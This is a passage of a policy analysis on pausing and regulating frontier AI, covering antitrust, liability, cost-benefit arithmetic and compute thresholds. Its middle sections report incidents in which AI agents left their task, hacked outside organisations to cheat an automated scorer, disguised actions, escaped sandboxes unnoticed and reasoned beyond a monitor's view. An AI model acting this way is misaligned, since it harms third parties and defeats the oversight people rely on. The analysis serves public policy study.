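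The plaintiffs have built their case on public statements, without leaked documents or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and confirmation from OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Publicly supporting the same idea does not amount to a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs may fail to prove that one exists. But a company that asks for permission to coordinate now risks having the request used against it in court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs do not deny that AI should slow down for safety's sake, but object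 to competitors arranging it privately.

Smaller companies also distrust the antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name" (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and regulators, who worry that the waiver could strengthen the largest companies.

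A waiver would also leave most of the race game unchanged, because companies could discuss safety without fear of a lawsuit but each would still gain a point by racing. A broader exemption could let them sign contracts that set fines for breaches, though these would bind only the companies that signed. A statute requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability would supply a penalty for racing. Felstead argues that it would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Ramos adds that a slowdown called by government would arouse less suspicion than one organised by the companies.

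### Whether customers can do the job

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks no new law is necessary. He argues that companies have every reason to avoid shipping unsafe products, because customers would leave. He also rejects the idea that competition leaves companies without a choice. "These are companies with agency," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in remarks quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). In his view, a chief executive who believes a product is unsafe can decline to launch it. If laboratories truly cannot contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down".

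He has a point about finished products. No statute made OpenAI halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and companies that sell to hospitals or banks can lose valuable contracts over a single serious failure. Nvidia's profit from fast AI development does not make the argument wrong.

The argument works best when customers are the ones who suffer, can see that something is wrong and can switch to another supplier. None of this applied to Hugging Face, which had no purchase to cancel. Customers who choose the most capable model may even reward a company for cutting its safety work short, if that is how the company got there first. A careful company can also ship a faulty product. Under30CEO gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose software update grounded flights around the world in 2024.

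### Liability and insurance

Huang's other answer is to apply existing laws. On October 14, attorneys general from eight states did this, each suing OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and helped users plan violence. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

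One advantage of liability is speed. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills submitted had not received even a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Under liability, lawmakers also don't have to choose a technical standard that may soon be out of date. The company decides how to prevent the harm and pays if it fails. In the race game, expected damages above 1 would work as well as a fine, provided that racing caused the harm.

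Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack in their suits. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community's health or safety, so the victims need not be users of OpenAI's products.

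But damages depend on the harm that occurred, so a company that takes a very large risk may pay very little if the result is a near miss. Amodei said the Hugging Face incident caused minimal economic damage, but warned that more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe.

Some of the states have asked for more than money. Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, and one proposed order would restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. If a judge agreed, the lawsuit would produce a rule set in advance, but it would apply to only one developer, and a state judge would have to decide what counts as adequate without a regulator's technical staff. Lawmakers who prefer liability because it avoids regulation could still end up with regulation, written separately by several courts.

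Compulsory insurance would partly address the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A developer would have to buy cover before training or releasing a model, so its premium would pay for some of the risk upfront. The insurer could charge more for poor safeguards or refuse cover, which could stop a project much as a regulator would. However, insurers usually set prices using past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to use. They also limit how much they will pay because they could go bankrupt themselves.

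| Harm | Loss of customers | Liability | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | Helps once users learn of it | Helps if the victim can prove the cause | Helps |
| Agents break into an outside company during a test | Little effect | Covers the actual loss, but not the larger risk | Helps if the policy covers testing |
| Damage exceeds the developer's worth | Comes too late | Pays only part | Pays more, up to the policy's limit |
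| Nobody can trace the damage to a developer | Little effect | Fails | Usually fails |
| People permanently lose control of an AI system | Comes too late | Comes too late | Cannot reverse it |

Liability is a good remedy for the first two harms, and Congress could strengthen it without limiting how fast anyone develops AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible. For harms that would bankrupt the developer or that nobody could undo, lawmakers have to act before anyone is harmed and can sue, so they have to judge how likely those harms are.

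## Weighing the danger against the cost of delay

A pause would delay the benefits of better AI even if no disaster was coming, so lawmakers have to weigh that loss against how much the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the evidence comes from smaller failures and tests. Most of it concerns one kind of disaster, in which AI agents do great damage that nobody asked for. To do that, agents would have to act against their developers' wishes, have the skill to do serious harm, and go unnoticed long enough to do it.

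### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is the best-documented case of agents defying their developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages and found a way onto the internet, neither of which OpenAI had enabled. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed their cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

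In the tests, each agent had to break into a piece of software, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on July 19, the day agents gained control of one of the company's own research clusters.

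OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway, largely to help the group fool the program that scored them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, always in small experiments.

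Agents can therefore organise an attack that no human ordered and keep it going for days. There is much less evidence that these agents wanted power or meant to harm people. When they discussed altering their records, they meant to deceive the automated scorer, and they never found a general way to do it. They also interfered with one another. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

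Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her alarm deserves attention because she had studied the incident closely, but it is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident came to a takeover.

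### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500 (Willison, 2026). But the search had missed a batch of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company was most worried about the reckless behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5.

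In August Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a case, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Press reports summarised by The News said that Meta's model had broken into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. The contractor Irregular had set up the tests for both Meta and Anthropic and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

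The Meta and Anthropic cases are therefore poor evidence that models can escape, but better evidence of what a model may do once it is outside, since a properly behaved agent would have left strangers' systems alone. But all these break-ins happened during hacking tests, so the rate of one in 23,500 cannot be applied to agents doing ordinary office work. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against people's intentions.

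### What agents can do, and who can watch them

In December Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence of the agents' skill from a simulated company network, which it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, so cost would deter very few attackers.

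The test was easier than a real attack because, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, which would limit how long a pause at the leading companies could keep that ability scarce.

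Skilled agents are less dangerous if people can catch them misbehaving. Developers usually have a second AI read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a report on the study by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. When a model solves problems this way, the monitor has no written reasoning to check.

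AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments for running agents, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The researchers had ordered the escape and removed the model's safeguards, so the test measured the model's ability to escape rather than how often it would try unprompted.

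In another test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Both may be true, but if models are harder to monitor, it is also harder to confirm that they are safer.

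### Why sceptics see an ordinary problem

A sceptic could read the summer's incidents as engineering failures. In an NPR interview carried by WUWM (2026), a reporter called Meta's case "basically human error". Much in OpenAI's own account also supports this reading. The company gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, ran them with reduced safeguards, connected them to shared software that could reach the internet, and failed to pass on an early warning. Each of these problems has a known remedy that does not require anyone to stop training models.

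This is a good argument against treating the incidents as proof that AI is uncontrollable, but it is less reassuring about the future. OpenAI repaired the system in early July, and the agents were communicating again within days. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded more complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. Better sandboxes would contain that tendency without removing it. Engineers have prevented most accidents in aviation and nuclear power under rules that required it, so even a lawmaker who accepts the engineering explanation may want mandatory containment standards.

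Other sceptics doubt that AI will change society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because building useful products and persuading organisations to rely on them is slower than improving the models. They would rather make society resilient to AI's failures than restrict who can develop it. Their argument works well for economic effects, but the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on adoption. If they are right, a delay would do less harm, since companies that need years to absorb existing models would lose little by waiting for the next one.

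President Trump signed the September accord on controlling AI's risks, so his administration evidently takes some of them seriously, even though he has used the word "hoax" about the danger.

### Expert estimates

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from an inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second question describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording affected the answers.

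A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. The superforecasters built their record on questions that resolve within a few years, where they could learn from mistakes, and nobody has such a record for extinction.

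Lawmakers need to know how much a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe, but none of these figures measures that, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. Without any reduction, even a high chance of catastrophe would not justify a pause. A pause that did little harm and removed most of the danger might be justified even if the chance were low.

### What arrives later

Amodei called for slower progress, but in the same essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A pause might cause more deaths like his father's. However, patients could still benefit from existing models, and laboratory work and clinical trials take time however good the AI is.

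Delay could also weaken security, because stronger models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but this loss seems smaller. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the tools to protect Britain already exist and organisations need to use them more urgently. Many organisations would gain more from an extra year of repairing their systems than from a better model.

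No established estimate exists of what a year's pause in frontier AI would cost the world economy, but forecasts of AI's benefits can give a rough figure. If AI will eventually raise yearly output by a share *g*, and a pause delays the whole rise by *d* years, the world loses *g* × *d* years of output. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years, assuming that companies could profitably use it for only about 5% of tasks. By that estimate, a one-year delay would cost 0.01 years of output, or about four days. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that widespread adoption would raise world output by 7% over a decade, in which case the same delay would cost 0.07 years of output, or nearly four weeks.

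Both forecasts predate today's AI agents and could be much too low. They also assume that AI provides a one-time gain. If AI instead makes the economy grow faster indefinitely, as Amodei hopes, a delay would reduce economic output in every later year.

### The break-even point

A pause is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than the cost of the delay divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A catastrophe that halved world output for 40 years would lose the world 20 years of output. If the delay costs 0.02 years of output, the pause would have to lower the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 0.02 / 20, or 0.1 percentage points. If the delay costs 0.5 years of output, the minimum rises to 2.5 percentage points.

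The table applies this to a one-year delay. The last three columns give the share of the total danger that the delay would have to remove under each estimate of that danger. They use the extinction estimates as rough stand-ins for the chance of a 20-year loss.

| Eventual gain in yearly output from AI | Cost of a one-year delay, in years of output | Break-even fall, in percentage points | Share to remove if the danger is 0.38% | If it is 3% | If it is 5% |
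|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Acemoglu) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| 7% (Goldman Sachs) | 0.07 | 0.35 | 92% | 12% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Impossible | 83% | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

People who expect modest benefits from AI should find a pause easy to justify unless they also think the danger is tiny. The choice is harder for someone like Amodei, who expects both enormous benefits and serious danger. If AI is going to double the world's output, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least five percentage points, which is the median researcher's estimate of the entire risk.

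The assumed loss matters just as much. Extinction would cost far more than 20 years of output, and if the loss is set at 100 years, the break-even figures fall to a fifth of those in the table. A $500 billion cyberattack would cost less than two days of world output, so no plausible reduction in that risk alone would cover the cost of a year's halt.

Output also leaves out the value of life itself. Suppose better AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world total. A year's delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. To save as many lives as it loses, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by 0.125 percentage points, or the chance of one that kills 100 million by 10 points. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones explains why health changes the balance. Extra income matters less to people as they get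 richer, so they should risk little for it, but extra years of life keep their value. A society might therefore accept a risk from AI for longer lives that it would refuse for economic growth.

A weak pause has little downside for the same reason that it has little benefit. If research continues and Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably postpones new medicines only slightly too.

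### When a pause increases the danger

The calculation changes if a pause lets a more reckless developer take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 3% chance if it pauses, while its careless rival has a 10% chance. If the rival has a one in ten chance of reaching dangerous capabilities first without a pause, the total risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 5.5%.

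If the careful developer pauses, the rival's chance of getting there first rises to *q*, and the total danger becomes (1 − *q*) × 3% + *q* × 10%. This is lower than 5.5% as long as *q* is below about 36%. If *q* rises to 50%, the danger reaches 6.5%, and the world also loses output to the delay. If that loss is 0.5 years of output, the pause breaks even only if the rival has no chance of taking the lead.

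These probabilities are invented, but they show why it matters which developers a law covers. A law that binds both developers removes the problem, unless a foreign developer is close enough to overtake them.

### What the extra time would be for

AISI's own experience is a small example of a useful pause. In August it reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests and would not restart them until it had tightened limits on internet access, set up live monitoring, and reviewed how it designed the tests. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its work. After July, OpenAI planned similar changes, including more isolated sandboxes, stricter control of its models' parameters, and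 much more computing power for monitoring.

Such work takes weeks or months, and it is clear when it is finished. Alignment, the problem of making a model's goals reliably match its developers' goals, has no agreed list of fixes, so nobody can promise that a year or two would be enough. Amodei argues that it is worth trying because researchers can now learn from the models themselves, which they could not do in 2023.

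This argument is stronger because models are becoming harder to monitor. The July investigators learned much of what they know by reading the agents' written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Researchers could therefore learn more from an extra year with today's models than from an extra year with their successors. But a pause provides this benefit only if companies put staff and computing power into safety while it lasts. If they use the year to prepare a larger training run, the danger may be about as great when the pause ends.

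### The risk of writing the rules too early

Critics of early regulation say lawmakers will misjudge the danger and then be stuck with rules based on that mistake. The July attack supports their argument. The Future of Life Institute recommended a licence for releasing models in 2023, but it would not have applied to the model behind most of the attack, which was never meant for release. A ban on training anything larger than the models already on sale might not have covered that model either, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. To write a rule that covered the attack, lawmakers in 2023 would have had to foresee a swarm of medium-sized agents cheating on an internal test.

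The objection is strongest against rules that depend on predicting which model will be dangerous, such as a pause above a fixed threshold, and weaker against rules that help the government find out what is happening. Two proposals do not require Congress to know what the next failure will look like. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be certain, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants reporting to be compulsory. An August letter to Meta, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), called for federal standards for testing and containment before a more serious incident occurs.

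Postponing legislation also risks error, because evidence about what AI agents are doing and why was getting worse in 2026, while people who want to wait for better evidence usually assume that it will improve with time. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how people might lose the ability to oversee AI, and by December AISI researchers had measured some of that decline.

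## Deciding which developers and systems the law covers

Even a mild rule, such as a duty to report incidents, must make clear which companies it covers. The usual legal definitions of AI are much too broad for this. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, defines AI to include any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve with more data, which would cover an ordinary spam filter. Lawmakers therefore have to add a narrower test, based on how much computing power went into training, how large the company is, what the model can do, or what the company uses it for.

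### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

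Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and two developers each use 15 trillion tokens.

- *70 billion parameters.* 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the model falls below the line.
- *400 billion parameters.* 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the law covers it.

In 2024, Meta released Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, which are very close to the two examples. With this much data, the threshold is about 111 billion parameters, so a developer could build a model with 110 billion and stay outside the law with almost no loss of quality.

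A model's design also affects how much computation its training takes. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* is the number of parameters used. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

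A regulator can use this figure before the model exists, and an inspector can check it against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with the cluster's records could tell whether a run lasted 65 days or 15. People outside the company usually have to guess, which is why many of Epoch AI's figures are rough.

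A law could cover data centres, which are easy to see. A March 2026 draft bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would stop the construction of new AI data centres, which it defines by the buildings and equipment on a site. But a new data centre may be used only to serve existing customers, and a company can train its next model in a data centre it already has.

### The lines in current laws and bills

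Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents. They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. New York's bill originally used training costs instead of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that adopted California's revenue test.

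Thresholds in two bills before Congress differ by the same factor of ten. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and would count publishing an open-source model as deploying it, according to Legisletter's unofficial summary, *S. 2938*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses 10²⁵, and a new secretary of AI would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

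| Law or bill | Compute line | Other conditions | Models above the compute line, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models; developers can contest the presumption | About 55–85 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The fullest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | About 10–20 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | About 10–20 |
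| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | Open-source publication counts as deployment | About 10–20 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Separate bans apply to systems with certain abilities | About 55–85 |

The last column roughly estimates the number of models worldwide, including some that a given law could not reach. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models at or above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had found 33 by mid-2025, and steady percentage growth from that count to the forecast range would put the total at about 55 to 85 in December 2026. For 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models. If three to five had reached that threshold by mid-2025, the same method gives about 10 to 20 now.

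### How a compute line ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the new model far below the threshold.

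The pace may now be faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that progress in software could be especially rapid because it doesn't require manufacturing anything first.

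Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on about 800,000 samples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. The Llama gained much of R1's skill at mathematics. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the Llama on them once took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one six-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

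New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But 1.7 × 10²¹ operations would take a single modern chip about 1,200 hours, and renting the chip for that long costs a few thousand dollars. Lowering the threshold that far would make the law cover university students.

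A training-compute threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better on hard problems if they can write more tokens before answering, and a company can run many copies at once. The training compute behind the Hugging Face attack would have been the same whether OpenAI ran one agent or 1,200.

Adding this computing to the total would create a different problem, because a model could cross the threshold through heavy use without becoming more dangerous. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the 70-billion-parameter model above would cross 10²⁵ operations after writing about 26 trillion tokens. Google reported in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month. At that volume, the model would cross the threshold in less than two days.

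### Adjusting the line each year

To adjust the threshold each year, the secretary would first have to decide what it is meant to cover. It would have to fall as algorithms improve to keep covering the same level of ability, but rise as companies spend more to keep covering only the leading models. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. The table uses a factor of 4.5, along with the eight-month halving time.

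| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line that follows a fixed level of ability | 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Line that follows the largest models | 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

After one year, the first approach would cover both of the example models and the second would cover neither. After two years, the second line would be about 160 times as high as the first. A secretary who moves the line in either direction can claim to be keeping it up to date, so companies have a strong reason to lobby for a higher line. Congress could limit this discretion by stating the purpose of the adjustment in the statute.

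A large training run can last for months, so if the threshold is lowered during that time, a developer may start below the old threshold and finish above the new one. Applying the threshold in force on the day training starts would solve this, although companies might then rush to start before a reduction.

California's legislators kept control over who the law covers. They removed the attorney general's power to change this and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations. No official can quietly weaken the law by narrowing its coverage, but the coverage also won't change unless the legislature acts.

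Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would make the regulator's workload predictable. But one company's enormous training run could exempt its rivals from the law. A model with dangerous hacking skills would also no longer be covered once much larger models existed, even though it would be just as dangerous.

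### Company size

Revenue is the easiest of the four tests to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. A revenue threshold also spares small firms the cost of compliance. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot get under the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence before selling any other product, raised $3 billion in its first year without any sales. A revenue test would exempt it until it had customers, and by then the most dangerous work might be over. Revenue is a better guide to how much paperwork a company can afford than to whether its model needs testing.

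### Measured capability

A capability test directly measures the abilities that worry lawmakers. President Trump's June executive order uses a test of hacking ability. The result can be clear-cut, as it was in AISI's test on a simulated company network.

But such a test comes too late to determine who needs permission to begin training. The result also depends on the tester, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones or with more time. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Few organisations besides the developers have the staff and access to test models well, and a regulator that relies on a company's own tests lets the company decide whether the law applies.

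### Kind of activity

Lawmakers who fear recursive self-improvement could instead cover any company that uses AI to automate AI research. The rule would include small laboratories with efficient methods, and models that are never released outside the company. It would miss a model that can help design a virus but plays no part in AI research.

The activity is hard to define because it is a matter of degree. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that companies disagree about how much of it counts as recursive self-improvement. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* warns that the change is unlikely to be a single recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view.

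A regulator would therefore need figures from inside the companies. In a paper described by InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others propose auditors inside the companies and compulsory reporting of four indicators:

- the share of research that AI has automated
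- the pace of progress
- how the company divides its research spending
- the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions

Lawmakers could base a threshold on these figures, but companies would have to calculate them in the same way. Anthropic, for example, estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. According to CityNews, "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Another company might count only tasks that its model could complete in full, and report a much lower figure for the same work.

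### Trying the superintelligence definition on a present model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause models above its compute threshold, but it would ban superintelligence and its "precursors" based on their capabilities. The definition changed in September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. GPT-4 arguably met that description in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had outscored most human candidates on a simulated bar exam and many other tests.

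By September 23 the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

A regulator applying the newer wording to GPT-6 Astra would first have to decide which humans to compare it with. As a hypothetical example, suppose the regulator tests Astra in 20 domains and finds that it beats the median adult in 18, the typical specialist in 9 and the best person in the world in 3. Astra would then be a superintelligence by the first comparison but not by the other two.

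The list of domains matters as much. Suppose the regulator compares Astra with typical specialists, and Astra wins nine of 20 domains, including programming. If the regulator splits programming into five domains and Astra wins them all, it now wins 13 of 24. Because that is a majority, Astra would count as a superintelligence even though its abilities haven't changed.

The part about destroying or disempowering humanity is even harder to assess, because nobody can test for it directly. A regulator would have to infer whether a system could do it from narrower abilities, such as hacking and evading monitors, and experts disagree widely about what those abilities imply.

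### Trying the precursor traits

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six, including the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and that any one of them is enough to make a system illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also names deceiving humans, a system's ability to modify its own functions, and "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

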